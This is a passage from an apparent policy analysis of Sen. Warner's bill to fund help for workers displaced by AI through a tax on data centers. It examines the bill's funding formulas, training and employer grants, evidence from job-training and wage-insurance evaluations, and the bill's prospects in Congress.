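Warner told TechCrunch in March that he wanted the tax to bring "tangible benefit to communities." His examples were training for nurses, courses in AI skills and Henrico County's housing fund. People living near data centers could reasonably have taken this to mean that some of the money would come back to them.

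The fund bill divides training-account money among local areas in the same proportions as existing WIOA grants for adults and dislocated workers. Those grants go to the states first, by formulas set out on GovInfo:

| Share of the grant | Adults | Dislocated workers |
|---|---|---|
| One-third | Unemployed people in areas with at least 6.5 percent unemployment | All unemployed people |
| One-third | Unemployed people above 4.5 percent of the labor force | Unemployed people above 4.5 percent of the labor force |
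| One-third | Low-income adults | People unemployed for at least 15 weeks |

Counting only the unemployed above 4.5 percent makes a big difference to a state with a good job market. Imagine two states with 2 million people each in the labor force. Unemployment is 4 percent in one and 5.5 percent in the other, and the same proportion of the unemployed in each have been looking for at least 15 weeks. If the two states shared $10 million of dislocated-worker money, it would divide like this:

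| | 4 percent unemployment | 5.5 percent unemployment |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployed people | 80,000 | 110,000 |
| Unemployed people above 4.5 percent | 0 | 20,000 |
| Grant | $2.8 million | $7.2 million |

The second state has 38 percent more unemployed people and gets about two and a half times as much money.

Virginia does badly under this formula. It has about 2.6 percent of the country's population but receives 1.2 percent of this year's dislocated-worker grants, according to figures in the U.S. Department of Labor's *WIOA Dislocated Worker Activities State Allotments*:

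| | 2026 grant | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| California | $259.2 million | 23.7% |
| Puerto Rico | $88.0 million | 8.0% |
| New York | $82.6 million | 7.5% |
| Texas | $60.8 million | 5.6% |
| Virginia | $13.0 million | 1.2% |

If the Fund put $1 billion into training accounts and Virginia's local areas got 1.2 percent of it, they would share about $12 million. A single Virginia data center that installed $1 billion worth of servers would owe $168 million more in tax in its first year.

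Returning so little to Virginia breaks the March promise as most people would have understood it. It might still be the right choice, because the people who lose work to AI mostly live elsewhere. But the formula doesn't target those people either. It counts the unemployed, so it misses graduates who have settled for worse jobs or gone back to school. California's large share fits the Stanford payroll data, in which young workers in exposed occupations fared worst in the West. That match is partly luck, since the formula doesn't measure exposure to AI.

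States' shares also change slowly. No state's share of the dislocated-worker grants can fall by more than 10 percent or rise by more than 30 percent in a year. In 2026, 36 of the 52 recipients (the states, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico) got the minimum this rule allows and five got the maximum, so for most recipients the previous year's share determined the new one. The formula also relies on old data. The U.S. Department of Labor used unemployment figures from late 2024 to September 2025 for dislocated-worker money that states began to receive in July 2026. Its counts of low-income people come from surveys taken between 2016 and 2020, before ChatGPT was released.

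Governors would unintentionally influence how the Fund's training-account money is divided. The money would go straight to local areas, in proportion to the federal grant money they receive after their governor keeps a share for statewide work. A governor can hold back up to 40 percent of the state's dislocated-worker grant. One who kept 40 percent would leave local areas $60 of every $100, while one who kept 15 percent would leave them $85, so the second governor's areas would also get more from the Fund. A separate proposal to rewrite WIOA this year would let governors keep another 10 percent of their states' grants, which the National Association of Workforce Boards criticizes in *Why the A Stronger Workforce for America Act of 2026 Falls Short*. If only some governors used that power, they would reduce their own areas' share of the Fund.

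A better formula would combine part of the existing one with a measure more closely tied to AI's effects, such as the drop in entry-level hiring among an area's residents. Congress could exempt the new part from the yearly limits so that funding could adjust quickly to sudden changes. If Warner still wants to reward places that host data centers, the bill would need a separate share for them, which would leave less for displaced workers.

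### Degrees and certificates

The credential grants would pay for degrees and certificates in fields where employers need workers. The money would go from the labor secretary to a state, then to its higher education agency, and then to a college or training company, which would choose the students. The six priority groups would not apply to these grants, so a college could give every place to people who already have good jobs, as long as they were training for a field in demand.

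Students would pay a third of the cost when they enroll, and another third if they don't finish. For a $9,000 course:

| | Student pays | Left for the grant |
|---|---|---|
| Finishes the course | $3,000 | $6,000 |
| Drops out | $6,000 | $3,000 |

The charge for dropping out should discourage people from signing up for courses they don't intend to finish, but it applies whatever the reason for leaving. Someone who fell ill would owe the second $3,000, and so would someone who left early to take a job, even though the Fund is supposed to help people find work. A student who left in the first week would owe as much as one who left just before the final exam.

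The upfront payment could be a bigger obstacle. The bill requires students to pay a third of the whole program's cost at enrollment, so someone starting a $40,000 bachelor's degree would need about $13,300 on the first day. Few people who have just lost a job could pay that. The requirement also conflicts with an endorsement collected by Sen. Mark Warner's office, in which Shalin Jyotishi of the think tank New America praised the bill for helping workers "without asking anything of everyday Americans."

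The same $9,000 course could be free to someone with a training account, subject to any limit the local board sets. People who got good advice would apply for an account first, but people who went directly to a college might never hear of one.

Colleges would have little reason to keep their students enrolled, because they could collect the full price whether or not students finished. They might even collect more. If a college had already taken $6,000 from the grant when a student dropped out, it would also receive the student's second $3,000, and the bill doesn't require it to refund anything. A drafter could let students pay in installments, charge dropouts only for the teaching they had received, and excuse those who leave because of illness or a job. Withholding part of the college's money until the student finishes would give the college a reason to help the student finish.

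### Partnerships with industries

In a sectoral partnership, employers in one industry work with colleges, unions or other groups to train people for jobs the employers expect to fill. For example, a hospital, a nurses' union and a community college could set one up to train nurses, which was one of the uses for the money Warner suggested in March. The bill would pay for partnerships among at least three such organizations. The partnerships could also test a basic AI skills certificate that different employers would accept.

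Local boards would choose the partnerships and give priority to those that meet any one of five conditions. One is a commitment by employers to interview, hire, keep or promote people who complete the program. Another is a certificate that workers can take from one employer to the next. A partnership could therefore get priority for its certificate even if no employer had promised to interview anyone. Requiring the employers' commitment would protect students from training for jobs that don't exist.

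### Grants to employers

Employers could get money to keep workers whose jobs AI is changing, move them to other jobs or help them leave. The employer would submit a plan that names the workers, describes how AI is changing their jobs and explains how the money would help them. It would also sign a compact with the labor secretary covering:

- targets for how many workers it will keep, move or help to leave
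- notice to the workers and consultation with them
- pay and benefits for those who move to new jobs
- reports on what happens to them
- repayment of the grant if the employer breaks the rules

These conditions make the grants better than a plain subsidy, but some are loose. The bill doesn't define "responsible transitioning," the third way of meeting the targets, so a company might claim it after laying workers off with a few hours of career counseling. The repayment clause covers failures to meet the bill's requirements for plans and compacts, but it isn't clear that missing a target would count. The bill should state how many workers must still have a job after a year and require the employer to repay part of the grant if it falls short.

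The larger risk is paying employers for training they would have done anyway. Suppose a company needs to retrain 400 employees at $5,000 each and would have trained 300 of them without help. If a grant covers the full $2 million, only 100 more people are trained, at a public cost of $20,000 for each additional person. If the company paid half and still trained all 400, that cost would fall to $10,000.

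WIOA's rules, published on GovInfo, let local boards spend no more than 20 percent of their money on training for people who keep their jobs, and require employers to share the cost. The fund bill's employer grants have neither rule. The grant money must add to what employers already spend, but nobody can check this without knowing what they would otherwise have spent. A practical substitute would be to cover only training spending above the company's average over the previous three years.

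Warner's Investing in American Workers Act, a December 2025 bill on employer training, would favor training that leads to recognized credentials, especially for workers with low and moderate incomes (Sen. Mark Warner's office, *Warner, Krishnamoorthi Introduce Legislation to Help Workers Adapt to AI-Driven Economy*, 2025). The fund bill calls for information about the quality of any credential but doesn't require one, and employers decide which of their jobs they expect AI to affect. Companies that pay the data center tax could also apply for grants. Amazon, for example, could lose bonus depreciation on its servers and then receive a grant to retrain its office staff.

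### Child care, labor data and pilot programs

People in training could get help with housing, child care, transportation, health benefits and anything else the labor secretary considers necessary. This help could determine whether a parent finishes a course, but it could also cost more than the course. WIOA provides such help only to people who can't get it from another program, a condition the fund bill leaves out. The bill also requires the secretary to provide these services without explaining how a federal department would arrange local ones such as child care. Giving the money to local career centers would be simpler.

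The data program might be the best value in the bill. It would pay states to add job titles, hours and work locations to the wage records they collect from employers. Officials could then see, for example, how many junior accountants companies in a state had hired each quarter. The debate over AI and jobs is short of counts like this. The program would need little of the Fund, because federal grants to states for labor market information total only $32 million this year. Adding 1 percent of $6.6 billion would triple that amount.

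The timetable for this work needs correcting. The secretary would spend $3 million on a study of gaps in the data, with initial results due within 90 days of "the date of enactment of this Act." But those words would become part of WIOA, which Congress enacted in July 2014, so on a literal reading the results were due in 2014. Even if the deadlines were counted from 2027, the secretary would have to set aside money for better data about six months later, when the Fund might still be empty.

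The pilot programs leave the most room for new ideas, including portable benefits, apprenticeships, extra unemployment benefits and wage insurance. Wage insurance makes up part of the difference when someone has to take a lower-paid job. If a worker went from $60,000 a year to $45,000 and the insurance covered half the gap, it would pay $7,500 a year. It could help people who benefit least from training, such as a 60-year-old who needs a job now. The bill calls for a "limited" pilot program, so most workers would have no access to it even if the pilot worked well.

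### Dividing the Fund among its uses

The bill doesn't set any program's share of the money, apart from the $3 million for the study. The labor secretary would have to spend some money on better data and on pilots, but could choose not to fund training accounts, credentials, partnerships or employer grants. One secretary could give most of the Fund to employers, and the next could cancel those grants and spend the money on tuition. Local boards would have trouble hiring staff for a program that might end within a year.

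Some flexibility is useful because nobody knows yet which workers will need help in 2030. The bill could keep much of that flexibility by setting minimums and maximums instead of exact shares. For example, it could require that at least 60 percent go to services for workers in the priority groups and no more than 20 percent to employers, the same limit WIOA sets for training people who keep their jobs. The bill also has no limit on administrative costs, which could add up when the money passes through three or four organizations.

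Congress would get evidence of results rather late. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, would have to review the Fund within three years of the bill's passage. If the first full year of money reached career centers two years after passage, the auditors would have at most a year of results from it, and many students would still be in class. The labor secretary's report on whether to extend the programs would come between the fourth and fifth anniversaries, so it could arrive on the day the programs closed. Moving that deadline to the end of the fourth year would give Congress a year to decide. Local boards would also know whether to keep enrolling people in courses longer than a few months.

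## Choosing help that raises displaced workers' earnings

The labor secretary can use the results of past programs to help decide how to divide the Fund. Advice from career center staff has raised earnings at a low cost. Ordinary training vouchers have a weaker record, but some courses focused on a single industry have led to much higher pay for years.

A trainee's later earnings are weak evidence that a course worked, because most people who have just lost a job will earn more two years later whether or not they take one. Researchers also need to know what similar people earned without the help. The most reliable method is to offer the help to some applicants, chosen at random, and track the earnings of everyone who applied.

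### The national test of career centers

The federal government commissioned a test of this kind, the Gold Standard evaluation, for its adult and dislocated-worker programs. Mathematica's *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* reports the results. The research firm randomly selected 28 local areas and enrolled more than 35,000 career center visitors in the study, most of them in 2012. The programs then operated under WIOA's predecessor but offered much the same services as they do today.

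All visitors could use basic services, such as computers and job listings. One group got nothing more from the programs, a second could also get individual help from staff, and a third could get both individual help and money for training. These limits lasted 15 months, and people could still look for help elsewhere.

Access to individual help raised earnings by about $7,100, or 20 percent, over 30 months, according to surveys. Government employment records showed a gain of only $3,300, or 7 percent, over 36 months, and almost none of it came after the second year. The lower figure is safer for planning because the records cover the whole sample and don't rely on people's memories, although they miss self-employment and some other work.

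Even $3,300 is impressive given how little extra help people received. On average, those with access to individual help got just 27 more minutes of it than the basic group. Their counseling, workshops and similar services cost $620 per person, compared with $506 for the basic group. Including the extra training they found through other sources, the difference in cost was about $850. Staff may have helped them choose better courses, since 24 percent earned a credential, compared with 15 percent of the basic group.

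The results for training were inconclusive. In the surveys, people who could get training money earned about $3,700 less over 30 months than people who could get only staff help. In the records, they earned about $1,500 less over three years. Both differences could be due to chance. People in training normally earn less at first because they work less while in class, but this group's earnings never rose far enough above the other group's to make up for the loss.

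The test was weak because many people without access to training money found another way to pay. Fifty percent of the group with access took a course, compared with 41 percent of the group without it. If training had raised pay by $1,000 a quarter for each of the 9 extra trainees per 100 people, the group's average pay would have risen by only $90 a quarter. The study couldn't reliably detect a change that small, although Mathematica calculated that a gain of just $52 a quarter would justify the cost if it lasted until retirement.

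The evaluation gives reasons for caution about vouchers, though it doesn't show that training fails. The average voucher was worth $3,490. About a fifth of trainees left a course before finishing, and only 41 percent of those who trained for a particular occupation found work in it. Two earlier studies without random assignment found that training had no effect on dislocated workers' earnings two or more years after they enrolled.

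### Conflicting studies of Trade Adjustment Assistance

Trade Adjustment Assistance, the program for workers who lost jobs to foreign trade, offered much more than a voucher. Participants could train for two years or longer while receiving extended unemployment benefits. Two major studies of the program reached nearly opposite conclusions.

In an evaluation for the U.S. Department of Labor, Schochet and colleagues compared participants from 26 states with similar manufacturing workers who had lost their jobs in 2005 and 2006 but weren't eligible. Participants spent an average of 49 weeks in education or training, while the others spent 6. About 51 percent of participants earned a credential, compared with 21 percent of the others. Yet in the fourth year after losing their jobs, participants earned about $3,300 less than the others.

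Dolfin and Schochet (2012), in *The Benefits and Costs of the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program*, put the net loss to society at $53,802 per participant, about half of which fell on the participants themselves. To come out ahead, participants would have had to earn at least $2,124 a year more than the comparison group from the fifth year until they retired. (The estimate leaves out any benefit from making free trade politically easier.)

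Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, instead compared workers whose petitions went to more lenient investigators with those whose petitions went to stricter ones. Similar groups from the same industry could get different decisions depending on who handled their case. Hyman followed about 300,000 workers using Census Bureau earnings data.

Workers who used the program gave up about $10,000 in income while they trained, but after ten years they had earned about $50,000 more in total than similar workers who didn't retrain. A third of the gain came from higher wages and the rest from working more. The yearly advantage shrank to zero by the tenth year.

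Timing explains some of the disagreement. Many participants in the Department of Labor study finished their courses during the severe recession that began in late 2007, while the comparison group had more chance to find work before it. The four-year follow-up was also short for judging a program that could keep people in class for two years.

The estimates also depend on the comparison group. Schochet and colleagues matched workers on age, work history and other recorded traits, but participants may have had worse prospects in ways the data didn't capture. When Dolfin and Schochet instead compared participants with workers who had used up their unemployment benefits, the estimated loss to society fell to $27,494. Hyman's method is less vulnerable to hidden differences because workers didn't choose their investigator. But it mainly measures the effect on borderline cases, since investigators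 would agree about the clearest ones.

Hyman's study is stronger evidence that long retraining can help, but the program was expensive. Training cost about $10,000 a year and the extra unemployment benefits about $15,000, so two years of both came to about $50,000, as much as a worker gained in earnings over a decade. Hyman estimated the program's annual return at between zero and 9.1 percent and considered this a lower bound.

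The gains faded only in states where training was short, and Hyman suspects that the skills people learned there became obsolete. Courses designed for an economy with AI could have the same problem. The program also helped workers leave struggling areas. Where unemployment was high, trainees were about 20 percentage points more likely to move to another local labor market and 28 points more likely to change industries. The Fund could support such moves by paying for courses outside a worker's home area and for the cost of moving there.

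### Training for one industry

The most encouraging evidence comes from programs that choose an industry with good jobs, find out what its employers need and train people for those jobs. Katz, Roth and colleagues (2021), in *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?*, reviewed four randomized evaluations with a total of 6,465 participants. Earnings rose by 14 to 38 percent in the year after training. In the three evaluations that tracked participants for longer, the gains were still 12 to 34 percent at the latest follow-up.

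One of the four evaluations was WorkAdvance, which tested the same basic model at four organizations. It enrolled 2,564 people in New York City, Tulsa and northeast Ohio between 2011 and 2013, according to Schaberg and Greenberg (2019), in *Costs, Benefits, and Five-Year Impacts from the Workadvance Evaluation*. The results varied considerably among the organizations, as the two New York ones in this table show:

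| Program | Training | Effect on earnings | Net cost per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per Scholas (WorkAdvance) | 15 weeks, information technology | +26% in year 2 | $4,459 |
| St. Nicks Alliance (WorkAdvance) | 5 to 12 weeks, environmental cleanup and related work | Little effect in year 2 | $7,527 |
| Project QUEST | 1 to 3 years, health care | +15% in year 11 | About $10,500, plus college costs |
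| Year Up | 6 months of classes and a 6-month internship, mainly technology and business | +34% in year 5 | $23,135 |

Per Scholas raised its trainees' earnings by a total of $28,661 over five years, more than six times its net cost. Year Up was much more expensive, but its benefits to society over five years came to 1.66 times its cost. Project QUEST, in San Antonio, took the longest to raise earnings. Its students earned slightly less than the comparison group for two years while most were in college, and the gain became clear only in the fourth year.

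The choice of industry matters. St. Nicks got more people into its target industry, but jobs there paid about the same as jobs elsewhere. Per Scholas got people into computer jobs that paid much more than the jobs they could otherwise get. In most of these programs, people earned more over the long run because they had better jobs, while the share of people with any job rose little or only briefly.

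Newer trials have had less consistent results. Katz and colleagues describe an Illinois manufacturing program that raised earnings by 28 percent in the second year. But three health care programs with courses of six to eight months produced no detectable gain within three years. Their participants received little more training than the comparison groups, and the jobs they trained for paid less than Project QUEST's.

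### What the successful programs do

The programs with the largest gains screened applicants for motivation and basic skills. Per Scholas required a high school diploma or its equivalent, and other WorkAdvance providers required reading and math at a sixth- to tenth-grade level. The researchers randomly divided applicants who passed the screening into a program group and a control group, so screening alone can't explain the results. But it limits whom the results apply to, because a course that works for these applicants may be too hard for someone who reads at a fourth-grade level.

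Close ties to employers help a program teach the skills they want and persuade them to consider candidates they would normally overlook. A recognized credential lets workers take those skills to another company. At Per Scholas, 54 percent of people offered a place earned a relevant credential, versus 8 percent of the comparison group.

That portability also helps explain why companies provide too little of this training. Suppose a company pays $8,000 to teach a worker a skill worth $4,000 a year to any employer in the industry. If the worker leaves after a year, the company loses $4,000 and a competitor gets the benefit. A public program can pay for the course because it still meets its goal if the worker uses the skill at another company.

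Coaching, job placement and help with personal problems probably also matter, but they don't seem to be enough. Two WorkAdvance providers at first placed some people in jobs before training them. Staff found this worked poorly and mostly abandoned it. Later participants, nearly all of whom trained first, appeared to do better, although the difference could have been due to chance.

### Why gains may shrink as programs grow

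Expanding these programs quickly could weaken them. A provider that has to fill ten times as many places may accept less prepared applicants, hire less experienced coaches and run out of employers with good openings. If thousands of people in one city earn the same certificate, it may no longer help them stand out to employers, and pay for the job it trains them for could fall.

A randomized trial can miss harm to people outside the program. If a bank has one opening and a trainee gets it ahead of another qualified applicant, the trial counts the trainee's new job but not the other person's loss. Crépon and colleagues tested for this in France by varying how many young jobseekers in each area got help finding work. Katz and colleagues report that a substantial part of the gains from this help came from other jobseekers' losses where unemployment was high, but not where employers needed workers.

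This could be a serious problem for graduates competing for fewer entry-level office jobs, because better résumés might change who gets hired without increasing the number of people hired. Training people for jobs that employers struggle to fill is less likely to have this effect.

### Wage insurance

Congress added a small wage insurance program for older workers to Trade Adjustment Assistance in 2002 and a permanent version in 2009. Under the later rules, the program covered half the gap between a worker's old and new pay for up to two years, to a maximum of $10,000.

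Wage insurance gives people a reason to accept a job sooner. If a worker who used to earn $48,000 is offered a job at $40,000, the insurance adds $4,000 a year, so the offer is worth $44,000 while the payments last. Unemployment benefits normally stop when a person returns to full-time work, which gives some people a reason to keep looking.

The insurance was available only from age 50, so economists could compare workers just above and just below that age. Eligible workers went back to work sooner and earned more in total over the following years, mainly because they spent less time without a job. The economists concluded that the program paid for itself. The program served older people who had lost jobs to trade, so it is hard to know whether younger office workers would respond the same way.

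For a 58-year-old accountant, wage insurance may still be a better choice than a two-year degree. In the Department of Labor study, Trade Adjustment Assistance continued to reduce older participants' earnings through the fourth year, while the effect on younger participants became too small to distinguish from zero. But wage insurance would not help a graduate who has never had a full-time job, because the graduate has no earlier wage to insure.

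### Office workers and graduates

Most of these studies followed people unlike the ones Warner worries about. In the Gold Standard evaluation, 77 percent of participants had no more than a high school education. Trade Adjustment Assistance mainly served factory workers, and the industry programs mainly served low-income people without degrees. A laid-off financial analyst may learn faster than these participants but also has more pay to lose by starting over.

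*How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) examined 1.6 million instances of job training under WIOA from 2012 to 2023 and compared trainees with similar people who received only job search help. Workers from occupations highly exposed to AI gained from training, though about 25 percent less than workers from less exposed occupations.

AI-exposed workers who trained for AI-intensive jobs had earnings gains 29 percent smaller than those who took more general training, according to a study abstract quoted in *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution. The study's economists still estimated that workers in 25 to 40 percent of occupations could raise their pay by moving into more AI-intensive work.

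In a later version of the paper, Hyman and colleagues extended the data to 1.9 million instances of training through 2024. The earnings gain for workers from occupations highly exposed to AI rose from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 by 2022–2024. They attribute this mainly to moves into less exposed occupations. That supports paying for a clerk to become an electrician or a nurse, and suggests caution about general courses in using chatbots.

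The gain of $12,000 a year is far larger than any the Gold Standard evaluation found for training, and may be an overestimate. People who sign up for a course may be more determined than those who only want help with a job search, and matching the two groups on recorded traits can't fully correct for that. The first version of the paper also found that the gains came mostly from years when worker shortages were worst. Someone finishing a course in 2027 could face much slower hiring.

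Year Up is probably the closest model for new graduates. Its students were 18 to 24 and mostly had no degree, so they needed the classes more than a college graduate would. But the internship also gave them six months of professional experience, which graduates lack too when companies stop hiring beginners. The Fund could pay for similar internships and require the employer to interview each intern for a permanent job.

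Year Up and Per Scholas placed people in technology and business jobs, and AI can now do much of the entry-level work in those fields. The Per Scholas trainees in WorkAdvance started at least nine years before ChatGPT's release. Per Scholas had succeeded partly because it changed its courses as the industry changed, moving from refurbishing computers to a wider range of technical skills. A program that copied its old curriculum could train people for jobs that are disappearing.

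### An office worker who becomes a nurse

Warner's own example of a useful change of career was nursing. Take a 35-year-old who loses an office job that paid $50,000 and, without retraining, would spend six months finding another at $40,000. To become a registered nurse, this person takes a year of science courses and then a two-year associate degree, earning $10,000 a year from part-time work. These are illustrative figures, except for the support cost, which is Project QUEST's:

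| Cost over three years | Amount |
|---|---|
| Tuition, fees and books | $15,000 |
| Coaching and other support | $10,500 |
| Wages given up, after part-time earnings | $70,000 |
| **Total** | **$95,500** |

If the new nurse starts at $75,000, the career change adds $35,000 a year and covers its full cost in a little under three years of nursing. The median registered nurse earned a little over $93,000 in 2024, but that includes people with decades of experience. If the person could have found another office job at $50,000, the wages given up would rise to $95,000 and the gain would fall to $25,000 a year, so covering the cost would take almost five years.

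Some students will also drop out or fail the licensing exam. If six in ten become nurses and the others leave after a year with no increase in pay, it takes about three years of the graduates' higher earnings to cover the whole group's costs. That is still a good investment for people in their thirties, but someone who starts at 60 and graduates at 63 may not work long enough afterward to recover the costs.

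Project QUEST supports students through community college courses in nursing and other health jobs. It raised earnings by an average of 21 percent in the sixth year and 15 percent in the eleventh. These results are more modest than those in this example, partly because many people in the comparison group also trained. Within six years, 42 percent of them had a health care certificate, compared with 68 percent of those in the program.

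Katz and colleagues also cite a study by Grosz, who found high returns to courses such as nursing at community colleges that admitted students by lottery. The colleges used lotteries because they had more applicants than places. If the Fund pays students' tuition without adding teachers and hospital placements, a former office worker may take a place that another future nurse would have filled. Some of the money should therefore go to colleges that agree to expand.

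The average voucher in the Gold Standard evaluation would not have covered the tuition in this example, let alone living costs. It could have paid for a short nursing assistant course, but that leads to a very different job. At one WorkAdvance provider, the most common job among people who entered the target industries was personal care aide, an occupation with average earnings of only about $13,000 a year. A local board could report moving dozens of people into health care even if they were worse off than in their old office jobs.

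### Cash instead of training

Given this mixed record, Congress could give displaced workers money instead. Cash helps immediately and can't be wasted on a poor course. It also fits Warner's argument that AI companies should help pay for the disruption, because workers who lose income are owed something even if no college offers a suitable class.

The wages workers give up during training strengthen the case for cash. Suppose a course costs the Fund $5,000 and keeps someone out of a $3,000-a-month job for three months. The full cost is $14,000. If the course raises pay by $1,500 a year, recovering that cost takes more than nine years, and the skills may be out of date by then. If the Fund had given the worker the $5,000 in cash, the worker would have been better off by that amount immediately.

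But a course that raises pay by $6,000 a year covers the same cost in less than two and a half years, and the best industry programs have raised pay by about that much or more. Per Scholas turned $4,459 into $28,661 of extra earnings, which a one-time payment can't do. Hyman also concluded that the lasting gains from Trade Adjustment Assistance came from the training, not the extended unemployment benefits, and found no evidence that the program led people to delay looking for work.

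Training and wage support work best together when a course is long. Few people can give up $70,000 in wages to become a nurse, even if tuition is free. Wyden's "Transition Wages" would address this more directly than Warner's bill, which doesn't promise students a regular income. For people near retirement, or anyone without a good course nearby, wage support makes more sense than requiring training.

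### Dividing the Fund on this evidence

In the central revenue estimate, the Fund would receive an average of $6.6 billion a year. Once the programs were fully running, the labor secretary could divide it roughly like this. The costs per person are approximate and in today's prices:

| Use | Share | Amount | Cost per person | People helped each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counseling and job search | 15% | $1.0 billion | $900 | 1.1 million |
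| Training for one industry, including internships | 35% | $2.3 billion | $10,000 | 230,000 |
| Nursing and other long courses | 10% | $660 million | $25,500 over the whole course | 26,000 new students |
| Wage insurance | 20% | $1.3 billion | $10,000 at most | 130,000 |
| Ordinary training vouchers | 10% | $660 million | $5,000 | 130,000 |
| Data, evaluation and administration | 10% | $660 million | | |

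Counseling comes first because it is cheap and has the strongest evidence from existing career centers. Most people would see a counselor before receiving anything else, so the groups in the table overlap. Vouchers get a small share because they are useful for someone with a specific job in mind, but there is little reason to make them the main program.

The table includes no separate share for employer grants, but employers could take part in the industry programs, which teach skills workers can use at other firms. Katz and colleagues describe a trial in Uganda in which certified vocational training produced longer-lasting gains than training by individual firms. Uganda's labor market is very different from America's, but the result is a reason to test employer grants on a small scale before spending billions on them.

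The industry programs couldn't reach 230,000 people in the first year, about 35 times the number who took part in all four evaluations combined, including the comparison groups. It would be safer to start with perhaps 20,000 places at organizations that have already raised participants' earnings, then expand those that continue to do so. Counseling and wage insurance could grow faster because they need fewer new teachers and classrooms. But expanding wage insurance would require changing Warner's bill, which allows only a limited pilot.

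Local boards will probably have more qualified applicants than places in the best courses. They could use a lottery to choose among people with similar needs, then compare the earnings of applicants who got a place with the earnings of those who didn't. The first earnings data would arrive within a year or two, early enough for boards to move money away from courses that weren't raising earnings.

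## Getting the proposal through Congress

Warner introduced the fund bill on July 21, 2026, and the Senate referred it to the Finance Committee, according to PolicySoup's *S. 5055 (119th) Congressional Activities*. The U.S. Senate's record of the bill lists no cosponsors, and the committee does not appear to have held a hearing or vote on it. Lawyers at King & Spalding wrote in *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (July 2026) that two of Warner's other new bills were unlikely to pass in this Congress, but that the same issues could return in 2027.

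The fund bill will lapse when the new Congress begins on January 3, so Warner will have to reintroduce it under a new number. He will lose little by starting over, and he can correct the drafting errors, such as the clause that doesn't make clear whether the tax change expires. He will also need an ally in the House, because the Constitution requires bills that raise revenue to start there. The Senate can get around this by adding its own text to a tax bill the House has already passed.

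Two Senate committees could claim jurisdiction over the bill. Finance handles taxes, but most of the bill rewrites a job training law, and the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions normally handles job training. That committee received Warner and Budd's data bill in April, according to the U.S. Senate text. Wyden is the top Democrat on Finance, and Sanders holds the equivalent position on the labor committee. If both become chairmen in January, Warner will need the cooperation of two senators who want to go further than he does.

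### The votes in the new Congress

Warner won a fourth term on November 3 with 60.12 percent of the vote to Republican Bert Mizusawa's 39.62 percent, according to unofficial results in Potomac Local News' *Mark Warner wins fourth Senate term, defeating Bert Mizusawa* (2026). He has said this was his last campaign. His new term runs until January 2033, so if the bill became law in 2027, he would still be in office when the bill's five years ended.

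Democrats will have 56 Senate seats, including two independents, and probably 259 of the 435 House seats, according to Stevenson, in *Democrats Have 56 Senate Seats. Is That Enough?* Different ways of passing the bill need different majorities:

| Step | Votes needed | Republicans needed if every Democrat agrees |
|---|---|---|
| End debate on an ordinary bill | 60 senators | 4 |
| Pass a budget reconciliation bill | 51 senators | None |
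| Override a veto | 67 senators and 290 representatives | 11 senators and 31 representatives |

An ordinary bill needs a simple majority to pass, but opponents can prevent the final vote by prolonging debate, a tactic called the filibuster. This applies whether the fund bill stands alone or is part of a larger package.

### Passing it with a simple majority

Budget reconciliation lets the Senate pass tax and spending bills without a filibuster. Congress first adopts a budget resolution that sets how much certain committees must change revenue or spending, and those committees then write the bill. Republicans used reconciliation in 2025 to restore full bonus depreciation, with Vice President JD Vance breaking a tie in the Senate. Democrats could use it to take that tax break away from AI data centers, even if five of their senators voted no.

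Supporters probably couldn't pass the whole fund bill through budget reconciliation. Under the Senate's Byrd rule, a senator can object to any provision that doesn't change spending or revenue, or whose budget effect is incidental to its main purpose. If the presiding officer agrees, the provision is removed unless 60 senators vote to keep it.

| Part of the fund bill | Would it qualify? | Reason |
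|---|---|---|
| Denying bonus depreciation | Probably, with changes | It changes revenue, but loses money in later years |
| Moving the revenue into the Fund | Doubtful as written | Congress would still have to vote separately to spend it |
| Training accounts and grants | Only if the bill itself provides the money | Reconciliation doesn't cover yearly appropriations |
| Board, national strategy and audits | Probably not | They have little effect on the budget |

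To make the worker programs eligible for reconciliation, drafters would have to let the labor secretary spend the Fund's money without yearly appropriations. The budget resolution would need to include instructions for the labor committee, because the Byrd rule lets senators object to provisions outside the jurisdiction of the committee that wrote them.

The tax change would break a rule for reconciliation bills, which can't increase the deficit after the period their budget resolution covers, usually ten years. The government would eventually lose nearly all the money the fund bill raised. Some of those losses would come after that period because companies take up to 20 years to deduct the cost of certain equipment.

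Making the exclusion permanent would not fully solve this, because the Tax Foundation expects it would still be losing about $1 billion a year by 2036. A small permanent tax, such as Salinas's charge on electricity, could cover that loss, but the bill would then be tougher than the temporary one Warner proposed.

### President Trump's signature

Senators can't filibuster a reconciliation bill, but the president can still veto it, so reconciliation would help Warner only if Trump would sign the tax but fewer than four Republican senators would vote for it. That could happen if Trump accepted the tax as part of a larger deal, but if he supported it openly, four Republicans would probably vote for it too.

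Trump's latest action on data centers was to sign the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act on December 3, as the White House announced in *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law* (2026). The law speeds up federal approval of energy and infrastructure projects and aims to stop new AI data centers from raising consumers' electricity bills. Trump praised its bipartisan support and presented it as a way to compete with China, according to the Altoona Mirror's *Trump signs energy permits bill* (2026).

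Trump has accepted that data centers should pay for their power, but he may not accept a tax on them. Warner would be asking him to undo part of his own 2025 tax law, which the White House still promotes as the "Working Families Tax Cuts."

Overriding a veto would be difficult even for a popular bill. The permitting law passed by 62 to 33 in the Senate and 249 to 176 in the House, short of two-thirds in both. Philip Wallach of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank, told Stevenson that Trump was at about the weakest point of either of his terms. Wallach thought coalitions large enough to override him were no longer inconceivable. But such a coalition is unlikely to form first around Warner's tax, which has yet to attract a Republican cosponsor.

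### What the November vote shows

The permitting law is the best recent test of what both parties will ask of data centers. On November 9, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance it. This was a procedural vote to start debate (Greenwood, 2026, *Senators who voted against data centers paying own energy bills*). Ten days later, only 15 Democrats voted for final passage.

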